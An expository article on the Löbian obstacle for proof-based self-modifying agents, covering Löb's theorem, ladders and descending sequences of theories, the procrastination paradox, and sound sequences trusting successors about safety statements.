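# Whether every way round the Löbian obstacle must give up soundness, trust or goal completion

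## The Löbian obstacle and the three things at stake

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in mathematical logic about agents that act only on formal proofs. Such an agent cannot approve building another agent that reasons from the same axioms, even if the two share every goal and are equally careful. The name comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, works out what the theorem means for agents that build or rewrite agents, and much of the later work starts from its set-up.

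There are ways round the obstacle, several of them in that same paper, but each seems to have a drawback. Some leave the agent with false beliefs. Others let it trust its successors only about certain statements, or restrict the goals it can pursue. It is not obvious whether such drawbacks are unavoidable or just common to the approaches found so far.

A *successor* is any agent that another agent builds, including the later version of an agent that rewrites itself. An agent *licenses* a successor when it approves building the successor because the agent's decision rule allows it.

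### An agent that acts on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal G, a set of possible actions, and a formal theory T, which consists of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can check. T contains at least elementary arithmetic, along with whatever the agent assumes about its surroundings. The mathematical part is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, or ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory. If the agent does nothing of note, the outcome is a harmless default.

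Under the decision rule, the agent performs an act b only if it finds a proof in T of the sentence "if the agent performs b, then either G or the default outcome comes about". Call b *acceptable* when this sentence is true. The agent needs a proof even when b seems obviously acceptable.

Suppose a parent with this design considers building a successor with the same goal, theory and rule. As with any other act, the parent needs a proof that building the successor is acceptable.

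1. The parent reads the successor's program and proves that the successor performs an act b only if T proves that b is acceptable.
2. It proves that if the successor performs no act at all, the default outcome follows.
3. It infers that if T proves that b is acceptable, then b is acceptable.
4. Whatever the successor does, then, G or the default outcome results, so building the successor is acceptable.

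Reading the program is routine, and so is the case where the successor stays idle. The only difficult step is getting from "T proves that b is acceptable" to "b is acceptable". This step is an instance of the *soundness schema* for T, the collection of statements "if T proves φ, then φ", one for each formula φ. The schema formalizes trust in T. The parent needs it because it does not know which act the successor will choose or what the proof will look like. If the parent had the proof, it could work through it line by line and reach the conclusion without the schema.

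Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), restate the obstacle for an agent that compares expected utilities. Their agent has a fallback policy, which might be "do nothing", and an untrusted component that suggests acts. Each suggestion must come with a proof that the act is at least as good in expectation as the fallback. If the agent verifies the proof, it performs the act. Otherwise it follows the fallback policy. Three assumptions suffice for such an agent to license a successor of the same architecture. The first is that the act installs the successor, so that the act's value depends on what the successor does. The second is that the successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the parent's. The third is that the parent's theory proves the soundness schema for the successor's theory.

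The assumptions about installation and fallback concern the world, and a parent may well be able to prove them. The schema, however, is purely logical. The designers relied on it when they chose the architecture, since they believed that a suggestion with a valid proof would be good because what T proves is true. The agent needs to repeat this argument inside T, but the argument fails there.

### Löb's theorem

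Once formulas and proofs have code numbers, arithmetic can describe them. "T proves φ" then becomes a sentence about numbers, roughly "some number codes a proof of φ from the axioms of T", abbreviated □φ. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that Löb answered three years later with a more general result, that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. An agent's theory can therefore prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only for those φ it already proves.

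The proof needs three facts about provability. First, if T proves φ, then T also proves that φ is provable, written □φ. Second, T proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ. Third, T proves □φ → □□φ. The proof also needs the diagonal lemma, which says that for any φ there is a sentence B such that T proves B ↔ (□B → φ). The proof then assumes that T proves □φ → φ.

1. From the choice of B, T proves B → (□B → φ).
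2. Because that implication is itself provable, T proves □B → (□□B → □φ).
3. T also proves □B → □□B, so it proves □B → □φ.
4. The assumption turns this into □B → φ.
5. But "□B → φ" is equivalent to B, so T proves B, and therefore proves □B.
6. From □B and □B → φ, T proves φ.

When φ is a contradiction, written ⊥, the statement □φ → φ becomes □⊥ → ⊥. This means that T does not prove a contradiction, i.e. that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that if T proves its own consistency, T proves a contradiction.

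Let φ be "b is acceptable". If T proves the troublesome inference for every act b, then T proves that every act is acceptable, and the parent agent's decision rule no longer excludes anything. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, T would have to prove that no act is worse than the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy. If T is an ordinary consistent theory such as ZFC, it does not prove the inference, so the parent cannot license the successor. Fallenstein and Soares add that this failure is useful, because an agent with unrestricted trust in its successors can leave a button unpressed forever, confident that a later version will press it.

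Löb's theorem applies to each formula separately, so it still applies if the parent uses only part of the schema, such as the instances about safety or about the acts on its list. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a summer workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states more generally that a theory that proves its own soundness for any class of sentences proves every sentence in that class. Partial trust can therefore help only when parent and successor use different theories.

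### Consistency, soundness and the form of a goal

A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, and *sound* if all its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, because a contradiction is never true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, if a theory T is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "T is inconsistent". If the new axiom led to a contradiction, T would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the new theory is unsound, because its added axiom states that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in T, and no number does.

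A theory can consistently assert that a number exists even when no ordinary number fits the description. Any consistent theory of this kind is true of some structure, but that structure need not be the ordinary numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* illustrates this with Gödel's own unprovable sentence. Some structures satisfy all the axioms of T and also the negation of that sentence, so each contains an element that counts, within the structure, as coding a proof of it. T can refute this for each ordinary number, so the element must come after all of them. A structure that satisfies the axioms of arithmetic and contains such extra elements is a *nonstandard model*.

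Suppose an agent's goal is to post a letter, and the numbers in its theory count days. The theory can be consistent and still prove both that the letter is posted on some day and, for each ordinary day separately, that it is not posted on that day. In a nonstandard model, the letter is posted on a day later than every day that will ever come. The agent can therefore prove that its goal will be achieved, even though it never will be.

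How much harm an unsound theory can do depends on the logical form of the goal, and three forms matter most.

A *Π1 statement* has the form "for all n, a checkable fact holds". One example is the goal that the boiler never overheats, meaning that on every day n the gauge stays below the red line. Goals that something bad never happens are called *safety goals*. Fallenstein and Soares give the example that, at every time n, the AI has not yet destroyed the world, which has this form if the environment is computable. An agent needs only consistency to be right about the Π1 statements it proves. Suppose T proves that the boiler never overheats, but it does overheat on some day. T can reproduce the finite check that shows this, so T proves both the statement and its negation and is inconsistent.

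A *Σ1 statement* has the form "for some n, a checkable fact holds". An example is "the letter is posted on some day". A *completion goal* is a goal to get something done, with no deadline. Consistency is not enough for such goals, as the nonstandard postal day showed. The agent needs a theory with no false Σ1 theorems, a property logicians call 1-consistency. If the deadline is Friday, there are only finitely many days to check, and any consistent theory that settles by calculation whether the letter is posted in time settles it correctly.

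A *Σ2 statement* has the form "for some n, a Π1 fact holds". An example is the goal of mending a roof for good, which means that from some day onward the roof never leaks again. Finite observation can neither confirm this, because the roof may leak tomorrow, nor refute it, because the lasting repair may come later. A theory can be right about all Σ1 statements and still prove false Σ2 statements, so Σ2 goals need a stronger guarantee than Σ1 goals do.

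### The ladder of theories

Löb's theorem prevents T from proving its own soundness schema, but a stronger theory can prove it, and the simplest way round the obstacle uses a sequence of such theories. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, let T+2 be T+1 together with the schema for T+1, and so on. If T is sound, the statements added at T+1 are all true, so T+1 is sound, and the same reasoning applies to every later theory. Fallenstein and Soares start from ZFC. The consistency of the whole sequence then follows from the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a common assumption in set theory that goes somewhat beyond ZFC.

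Suppose the parent uses the theory T+7 and its successor uses T+6. The successor performs an act only if T+6 proves that the act is acceptable. The parent has an axiom that whatever T+6 proves is true, so it concludes that any act the successor performs is acceptable, and it can justify building the successor. The successor can justify building an agent that uses T+5 in the same way. After seven such steps, the agent uses plain T, which has no soundness schema for T or any theory above it. This agent can still perform any act that it directly proves acceptable, but it cannot use the same argument to justify building another agent that uses T.

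Later agents in the line can also prove less. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching hydra, which grows new ones by a fixed rule, and the player always wins eventually, whatever moves they make. PA proves this for each particular height of hydra, but it does not prove the single statement that covers all heights. PA+1 does, because PA can show that it has a proof for every height, and the schema lets PA+1 infer that the claim is true for every height. An ancestor high on the ladder might therefore approve a plan that depends on such a process ending, while its descendant at the bottom could not prove that the plan works.

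Starting above every finite rung still allows only finitely many rewrites, though nobody has to fix the number in advance. Mathematicians continue the count past the finite numbers with the infinite ordinals, in which ω comes after every finite number, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. T+ω combines the axioms of all the finite rungs, so an agent that uses it trusts T+n for every finite n. But when the agent builds a successor, it has to install one particular theory that it trusts. It may choose the millionth rung or the billionth, but that choice limits the number of remaining rewrites. Starting at T+(ω+5) postpones the choice by five rewrites. No larger ordinal allows an endless series of rewrites, because every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

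### Three principles that cannot easily go together

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe three requirements on a self-modifying agent. Each is reasonable on its own, but together they create the Löbian obstacle, and dropping any one of them removes it.

The *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that a parent should not have to foresee its successor's exact acts. If it could foresee them all, the successor would hardly be the more capable of the two. In the formal setting, the parent may reason about "every act that the successor performs" but may not work from a list of those acts. Without this restriction there is no obstacle, because the parent could compute the successor's choice and prove directly that it is acceptable, without appealing to the soundness schema. *Vingean Reflection* compares this to backward induction, the game-theory procedure that settles what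 to do at every later point before settling what to do now. An agent with limited computing power cannot plan that way, and much of the reason for building a successor is to leave some of the thinking to it.

The *tiling principle* is that an agent should be able to approve agents with the same design as its own, which should be able to approve more, and so on indefinitely, like identical tiles covering a floor. The ladder gives this up because each agent has a weaker theory than its parent, though they share a goal and a decision rule.

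According to the *naturalistic principle*, an agent is part of the world, and building or rewriting an agent is an action like any other and must meet the same standard. A special permission to build exact copies, or any agent that obeys the same proof requirement, would break this principle. It would work for copies, but it would not cover a successor with a better logic or a different architecture, which is the kind most worth building. The agent would also have to rely on its designers' judgement, with no argument it could check itself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, similarly avoids the question by assuming that its future versions will keep maximising expected utility.

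Under the naturalistic principle, an agent must justify even inaction. If it leaves its program alone, its successor a moment later will have the same program and the same theory, and Fallenstein and Soares treat the choice not to self-modify the same way as the choice to self-modify. *Vingean Reflection* describes the extreme consequence that a logical agent with a strong safety requirement may prefer to destroy itself, because it cannot prove that it will be safe if it continues to exist.

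The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. It cannot prove that a new machine with the same theory is trustworthy. It also cannot prove that a rewrite is better than staying as it is, because it cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Soares observe that, as far as the machine can prove, it might be inconsistent and, if left unchanged, might accept a faulty proof that happens to recommend the best possible policy, in which case the rewrite would be no improvement. This possibility is absurd, but the machine must prove it false before rewriting itself, and it cannot.

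### The general claim

The suspicion that every way round the obstacle gives something up grew out of experience with particular schemes. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* says that an agent needs to trust its successors, but that the strongest repairs lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. *Vingean Reflection* is more hopeful. It counts some known schemes as solving both the obstacle and the procrastination problem, but finds something missing in each. In one, the agent trusts an exact copy of itself on only a subset of its goals, and others require the agent to modify itself at every step.

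The *general claim* is a stricter version of this suspicion: any scheme that lets an agent license an endless line of successors with the same goal must weaken its trust, accept false beliefs or restrict its goals. This is not yet a mathematical statement, because "any scheme" has no fixed meaning. It can become a theorem for a definite class of schemes, such as agents that use proofs in formal theories, and remain a conjecture for the rest. But a single counterexample could still refute it, provided there is a test for each of the three concessions.

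An agent's trust in a successor it licenses is full if the agent's theory proves "if the successor's theory proves φ, then φ" for every formula φ, and weakened if it fails to prove this for even one φ. Where a scheme has no formal theories to compare, the test is whether the successor could reach a conclusion that the agent would decline to adopt, even though it knew the successor had reached it. This standard is so demanding that a scheme might fail it over formulas that none of the agent's goals will ever involve. A defence of the general claim that relied on such cases would be correct but not very interesting, so it matters which formulas a scheme fails on, as well as whether there are any.

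A line of agents fails the test for beliefs if any agent's theory proves a statement that is false of the ordinary natural numbers. A consistent theory can still fail, for example by proving that the letter will be posted some day when it never is.

The test for goals is whether an agent using the scheme, given a completion goal with no deadline, can keep licensing successors indefinitely and the goal still gets achieved. The scheme fails if it can handle only safety goals, or only goals with a time limit, or only goals for which delay carries a penalty. Weakened trust often restricts goals too, since an agent that trusts its successors only about Π1 statements can pass on only goals of that form. The two losses are still distinct, because an agent might fully trust its successors and yet use a decision rule that makes sense only for discounted rewards.

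A counterexample must keep soundness, trust and goal completion all at once along an endless line of successors. The line has to be endless because a finite one can keep all three. If T is sound, then in a ladder of seven rewrites down from T+7, every theory is sound, every parent has the full soundness schema for its successor's theory, and the goal can be anything the language can express. The ladder gives up length instead, so the general claim would be false if it didn't specify an endless line.

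## Why full trust in an endless line of successors makes beliefs false

The ladder of theories gives every parent full trust in its successor, but it ends after finitely many rewrites. An endless list of theories, in which each proves the soundness schema for the next, removes that limit. It is one kind of *descending sequence*, an endless list of theories in which each proves the consistency or the soundness of the next. An agent using any theory on the soundness list can license a successor that uses the next one. Consistent lists of this kind exist, but every theory on them proves something false, as a story about a button will show.

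### The button nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

The agent considers what would happen if it waited. Its successor would either press the button or wait, and the successor would wait only if it had proved that a later agent would press the button. Either way, somebody would press it. The agent concludes that waiting does no harm, so it waits. Every successor reasons the same way and waits too, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

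Every agent in the line follows its decision rule and has a proof that waiting leads to the goal, but the proof's conclusion is false. In the formal version, pressing is the fallback policy and has utility 1, while waiting has the same utility as the successor's policy. Waiting installs an identical successor with the same fallback, so if the agent's theory also proves the soundness schema, the agent can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. The informal version requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning. Almost the same paradox arises for agents that use probabilities.

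If all the agents used the same theory, Löb's theorem would explain the failure, because it would make that theory inconsistent. In a descending sequence of theories, no theory has to prove its own soundness, and all of them may be consistent. It is less clear whether the agents' beliefs about the button can then be true.

### The procrastination theorem

Take a computable list of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, meaning that a program can print the axioms of Tᵢ when given i. Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that if every theory on the list contains PA and each Tᵢ proves the full soundness schema for Tᵢ₊₁, then none of the theories is sound. Yudkowsky wrote up the result in 2013.

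The proof expresses the button story in arithmetic. The diagonal lemma gives a formula P(i) that is provably equivalent to "Tᵢ does not prove that P(j) holds for some j greater than i". P(i) represents "agent i presses the button", so each agent presses unless its theory Tᵢ proves that a later agent will.

1. Tᵢ proves "either P(i+1) holds, or Tᵢ₊₁ proves that P(j) holds for some j greater than i+1". This follows from the definition of P(i+1) and needs no trust.
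2. If P(i+1) holds, then P(j) holds for some j greater than i, namely i+1.
3. If Tᵢ₊₁ proves that P(j) holds for some j greater than i+1, then by the soundness schema there really is such a j, and it is also greater than i.
4. Tᵢ can carry out both of these inferences, so it proves "P(j) holds for some j greater than i".
5. P(i) states that Tᵢ has no such proof, so P(i) is false.
6. The same reasoning applies to every i, so P(i) is false for every i. The sentence that Tᵢ proved in step 4 is therefore false, and Tᵢ is unsound.

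Tᵢ can carry out the first four steps, but the last two use reasoning from outside the theories on the list. If Tᵢ could prove that every theory on the list contains PA and proves the soundness schema for the next, it could repeat the whole argument and prove that P(j) is false for every j, which contradicts the sentence in step 4. So if the theories are consistent, none of them can prove that the trust continues all the way along the list.

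The formula P(i) resembles Stephen Yablo's paradox, in which each sentence on an endless list states that all the later ones are untrue. Each of Yablo's sentences amounts to "it is not true that some later sentence holds", and P(i) replaces "it is not true" with "Tᵢ does not prove". *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a forum post, uses Yablo's list against a scheme with an endless series of truth predicates, each of which applies to sentences that mention only later predicates. A theory with these predicates refutes every sentence on the list. But if all the sentences after a given one are false, that one is true, so the refutations cannot all be correct.

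### How much trust the proof uses

Only step 3 uses the soundness schema, and it uses a single instance, for the sentence "P(j) holds for some j greater than i+1". When the list is computable, P(j) is a Π1 statement, because it means that no number codes a certain proof. The sentence is therefore Σ2, since it puts "for some j" in front of a Π1 statement. An agent that trusted its successor about only this sentence would still end up with a false belief.

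Logicians found the same limit in a different way. A theory is *2-consistent* if all its Σ2 theorems are true, or equivalently, if it is consistent with every true Π2 sentence (the negation of a Σ2 sentence). Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. The button argument also proves this. If Tᵢ proves that Tᵢ₊₁ is 2-consistent, it has all the trust that step 3 requires, so it proves a false Σ2 sentence and is not 2-consistent.

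Pakhomov and Walsh's own argument does not need a sentence about buttons. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) adapts it to a wider range of cases. In outline, the argument starts by adding an axiom D to a weak base theory, where D is the statement that a computable list of the forbidden kind exists.

1. Reason in the enlarged theory. By D there is such a list. Remove its first theory, T₀.
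2. It is a true Π2 statement that each remaining theory proves the 2-consistency of the next. T₀ is 2-consistent, so it remains consistent when this statement is added.
3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent, and T₁ is now the first theory on the list. With the added statement, T₀ therefore proves D.
4. So T₀ together with D is consistent, and the base theory together with D is consistent as well, because T₀ contains the base theory.

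The enlarged theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. The base theory therefore refutes D. The argument does not work for 1-consistency, so it does not rule out the sound sequences in which each theory trusts the next about a narrower class of statements.

The button proof needs a computable list because P(j) is Π1 only if a program can generate the axioms. If the list requires a more complicated definition, so does "Tᵢ proves", and the sentence in step 3 becomes more complex than Σ2. Trust in Σ2 sentences alone may then be safe. Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov each asked whether a sequence of 2-consistent theories could exist if the list were slightly too complex to compute, and Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how the list is coded. If a formula lists the axioms of each theory directly, a Π1 formula can define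 such a sequence but a Σ1 formula cannot. If the formula instead picks out a program that generates the axioms, and each theory uses the formula to identify the next, a Π2 formula can define such a sequence but a Σ2 formula cannot.

This is little help to an agent, which has to write its successor's axioms into a machine. If the first program and its descendants calculate which axioms each successor will use, the list of theories is computable. All six steps of the button proof also work for lists that aren't computable, as long as some arithmetical formula defines the list and each theory proves the soundness schema for the next theory as that formula describes it. The sentence in step 3 may then be far more complex than Σ2, but full trust applies to sentences of any complexity.

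Walsh concludes in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) that, in general, descending sequences are either complicated to describe or contain unsound theories. Π¹₁-soundness is a stronger property that concerns certain statements about sets of numbers. No endless descending sequence of suitably strong Π¹₁-sound theories exists, whether computable or not.

### The naive sequence

The theorem rules out soundness, but consistency is still possible. In the simplest candidate for a consistent list, each Tₙ consists only of PA and the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. This definition seems circular, since each theory depends on the next and there is no last one to start from. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, presents a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein, that exactly one list fits the definition. Diagonalization shows that at least one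 list fits, and Löb's theorem shows that any two lists that fit have the same theorems.

The theories on this list are inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so its soundness schema implies every sentence, including contradictions. A list on which every theory is inconsistent therefore fits the definition, and it is the only list that does.

A direct argument shows which feature of the definition causes this. Let X be the statement "every theory on the list is inconsistent".

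1. Suppose that PA proves X.
2. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Tₙ also has the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves a contradiction, then a contradiction holds". So every Tₙ proves a contradiction, and X is true.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

PA proves only truths, so the theories really are inconsistent. Step 3 relies on PA being able to prove, for all n at once, that Tₙ contains the trust axiom. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, an informal guide to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, calls the naive scheme "buck tossing" and describes the same weakness in another way. Every theory on the list has the same pattern of axioms, so T₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁ by raising every index by one. It can then use its trust in T₁ to prove its own consistency,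 which no consistent theory can do.

The obstacle is general. Łełyk and Walsh record a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay about computable lists of consistent theories containing PA. It states that if each theory in such a list proves the next one consistent, PA cannot prove that they all do so. The repair must therefore give every theory its trust axioms in a way that PA can confirm for each n separately but not for all n together.

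### A condition that always holds

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff achieve this by adding a condition. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is the standard set theory ZFC without the axiom of choice. Their theories are named T–0, T–1, T–2 and so on, where the dash is not a minus sign. T–n consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom "if ψ(n), then if T–(n+1) proves φ, then φ". The formulas may contain variables, so the axioms also cover statements about acts that the parent cannot name in advance.

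If ZF is consistent, then for any particular n, one can decode the number and check that it is not a proof of a contradiction in ZF. PA can reproduce this finite check, so it proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and every other instance. T–n can therefore drop the condition from its axioms and prove the plain soundness schema for T–(n+1), so each theory in the endless sequence fully trusts the next.

But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that statement implies that ZF is consistent. ZF proves everything that PA proves, so it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The argument against the naive sequence therefore stops at step 3, because it yields a contradiction in T–n only where ψ(n) holds, and PA cannot prove that it always does.

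This removes one route to a contradiction, but there might be others. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives a short consistency proof for a related sequence. It uses an idea that a comment on *Waterfall Truth Predicates* credits to Jacob Hilton, and for the T–n it goes like this:

1. Reason in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let N be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction.
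2. Then ψ(N) is false, and PA can prove that it is false. The extra axioms of T–N say nothing, so T–N has the same theorems as PA.
3. The condition does hold at N−1, so T–(N−1) amounts to PA with the soundness schema for PA. This is the theory PA+1 from the ladder. By the same reasoning T–(N−2) amounts to PA+2, and T–0 amounts to PA+N.
4. ZF proves that every finite rung above PA is sound, so T–0 is consistent.
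5. ZF has now proved "if ZF is inconsistent, then T–0 is consistent". This is equivalent to "if T–0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
6. Leave ZF, and suppose that T–0 really is inconsistent. ZF can check the proof of the contradiction and, by step 5, conclude that ZF is consistent. But then ZF is inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem.

So if ZF is consistent, T–0 is too. Whenever T–(n+1) proves φ, T–n can check the proof and use the soundness schema to conclude φ. T–0 therefore contains all the later theories, so they are consistent too.

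*Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents* recounts Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own proof, which starts by supposing that T–0 proves a contradiction. The derivation of that contradiction has a first false line. Since the axioms of PA are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, this line must be one of the conditional axioms. That axiom can be false only if ψ(0) holds and T–1 proves something false. The proof in T–1 then has a first false line of the same kind, and the argument repeats for T–2 and every later theory. So ψ(n) holds for every n, which means ZF is consistent. This reasoning needs only PA, a truth predicate for its sentences and a few axioms about that predicate. If T–0 really did prove a contradiction, this theory would prove that ZF is consistent, which it is too weak to do.

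### What T–0 proves about ZF

The condition prevents a contradiction, but T–0 now proves that ZF is inconsistent. The proof again uses Löb's theorem, this time with X as the statement "for every n, T–n proves that ZF is inconsistent".

1. Suppose that PA proves X. Each T–n contains PA, so it proves "T–(n+1) proves that ZF is inconsistent".
2. Reason in T–n, and suppose that ZF is consistent. Then ψ holds for every number, including n, so the conditional axioms apply. Whatever T–(n+1) proves is true, and therefore ZF is inconsistent.
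3. The supposition that ZF is consistent has led to its own denial. So T–n proves that ZF is inconsistent. This holds for every n, so X is true.
4. PA can carry out these steps, so it proves "if PA proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

So T–0 proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, although it also proves, for each ordinary number, that this number does not. Like the theory about the letter, it has only nonstandard models. The procrastination theorem produces a false Σ2 sentence, but the false sentence here, "some number codes a contradiction in ZF", is simpler. It is Σ1, so the theories are not even 1-consistent.

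The mistake about ZF also makes an agent that uses T–0 wrong about its own descendants. If N codes a contradiction in ZF, the condition fails at N, and the agent there has only plain PA and no special reason to trust its successor. The first agent is therefore certain that the trust ends after some finite number of generations, when in reality it never ends. It cannot say what that number is, because for any number it can name, it proves that the trust lasts longer.

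The same belief makes the agent confident that somebody will press the button. It believes that its line will reach an agent that uses plain PA. That agent will either press the button or prove in PA that somebody presses it later, and the first agent trusts PA. A comment on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a forum post that studies the paradox in a probabilistic setting, compares the agents' reasoning to an induction with no base case. Each agent shows that its own choice is fine if later choices are, but nothing guarantees that any agent ever presses the button. In T–0, the false theorem about ZF supplies the missing base case.

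*Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents* considers avoiding ZF by replacing ψ(n) with "n does not code a proof in PA that PA is consistent", but this makes the theories inconsistent, by nearly the same argument as for the naive sequence. Suppose that PA proves that every theory on the list is inconsistent. If the new condition holds for every n, each theory can use its trust in the next to derive a contradiction. If the condition fails for some n, PA proves its own consistency, so PA is inconsistent and so is every theory that contains it. Either way, every theory on the list is inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it does prove that every theory on the list is inconsistent, and the argument then shows that they are. With ZF in the condition, the second case of the argument fails, because a contradiction in ZF need not produce one in PA. But no choice of condition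 could make the theories sound, since the procrastination theorem applies to every computable list with full trust.

### Visser's sequence

The logician Albert Visser had built a similar sequence 25 years earlier, though not to study agents. *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (Visser 1988) contrasts it with the ascending hierarchies that logicians usually study, such as the ladder of theories, where each step builds on the earlier ones. Descending hierarchies, Visser writes, "rest on presumption". T₀ includes a claim that T₁ is sound, T₁ includes the same claim about T₂, and so on, with no theory that provides a starting point. Visser calls the theories "thoroughly ungrounded" and wanted to study this property.

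Łełyk and Walsh reconstruct the sequence over a weaker base theory than Visser's PA. In their version, Tₙ includes the full soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ if no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF, and otherwise it is just the base theory. The condition determines which axioms a theory has, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write it into each axiom. If ZF were inconsistent, all the theories from some point on would lack trust axioms. The consistency proof also uses ZF in much the same way, and Łełyk and Walsh note that these theories are not 1-consistent either.

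### Whether the false belief matters

One could defend T–0 by arguing that its false belief never affects anything in practice. The theory is consistent, which is enough for safety goals and for deadlines that the agent can check by calculation. The agent correctly answers no when asked whether any of the first billion numbers codes a contradiction in ZF, and it would do the same for any other limit, so no one will ever find it wrong about a particular number.

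This is a good defence for safety goals, but those goals do not require an agent to trust its successors fully. Trust in Π1 statements is enough, and Fallenstein's sequence provides that without false theorems. Full trust is most useful for completion goals, where the false belief can do real damage.

Suppose the agent can connect the button to a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and presses the button when it finds one. T–0 proves that the search succeeds, so the agent can prove that connecting the program leads to the goal. Its decision rule allows it to connect the program and switch itself off. If ZF is consistent, the program runs forever and nobody presses the button. The agent could have pressed the button itself, but the rule allows any act with a suitable proof, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that works.

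A different defence is that the button story could never happen. One commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubts that anyone could keep passing a task on forever in real life, and suspects that infinity causes the problem, since agents that can wait as long as they like run into similar puzzles elsewhere. Another points out that some agent will press the button if the line of successors has to end, either because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in a limit. The reply in the same discussion is that a person can immediately see, even in an infinite situation, that the only way to get the job done is to do it now. A formal account of reasoning that misses this fails to capture something people can do, which is a reason to be less confident in it generally.

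The point about finite universes is correct, but it helps only if the agents' theory limits how long they can wait. Agents that assume they can always wait another step may still be waiting when the universe ends. If their theory includes a last step, the goal has a deadline, and consistency is enough to make their beliefs about it true. The harm depends on the goal having no deadline. It does not require an endless line of successors, since in the search program example a single act by a single agent causes it. Someone who thinks no sensible agent should have goals without deadlines can reasonably regard T–0's mistake as harmless.

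Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented T–0 as a technical result, not as a set of beliefs for a real agent. It shows that Löb's theorem does not prevent an endless line of agents from trusting one another while their trust never falls below a fixed minimum (every T–n proves the soundness schema for PA). *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents* gives two reasons against using T–0 for a real agent: nobody wants such an agent to believe that ZF is inconsistent, and a theory with only nonstandard models is a handicap. Fallenstein also treats the unsoundness as a defect and worked with Paul Christiano on a sound sequence to replace this one.

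The objection about nonstandard models affects the case for building the agent at all. The designers of an agent that uses T–0 could not justify its architecture by saying that everything its theory proves is true. They would have to show separately that the false theorems cannot affect the agent's goals. Consistency is enough to show this for safety goals. No similar argument covers completion goals in general, because "some number codes a contradiction in ZF" has the same logical form as "somebody presses the button on some day".

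## How far sound theories can trust the next in line

The procrastination theorem forces false beliefs only where each theory trusts the next about Σ2 statements. Agents that trust their successors about simpler statements can form an endless line without believing anything false. Such a line can pass on a safety goal for ever. Completion goals are harder because some agents cannot find proofs of the required trust in time, even though those proofs exist.

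### Trust about safety

Fallenstein wrote up a sound sequence of theories in 2013, based on joint work with Christiano. Each Tₙ is PA plus the axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". As before, ψ(n) states that n does not code a proof of a contradiction, this time in ZFC. The axioms of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's T–n have the same condition but a stronger conclusion, that whatever the next theory proves is true.

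PA can check ψ(n) for any particular n, so each Tₙ proves outright that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The argument that showed T–0 to be consistent also shows that every Tₙ is consistent. Since Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the extra axiom of Tₙ is true, and its other axioms are those of PA, so Tₙ is sound. This argument for soundness fails for the T–n, because their axioms are true only if the next theory is sound, and consistency does not guarantee soundness.

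Fallenstein remarks that the condition can refer to T₀ itself instead of ZFC, so that ψ(n) means "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T₀". If T₀ were inconsistent, the reasoning used for T–0 would place T₀ at a finite level of the hierarchy that starts with PA, then PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and so on. The theory at that level would then be inconsistent. Anyone who accepts that the theories at all finite levels are consistent can therefore accept the whole endless sequence.

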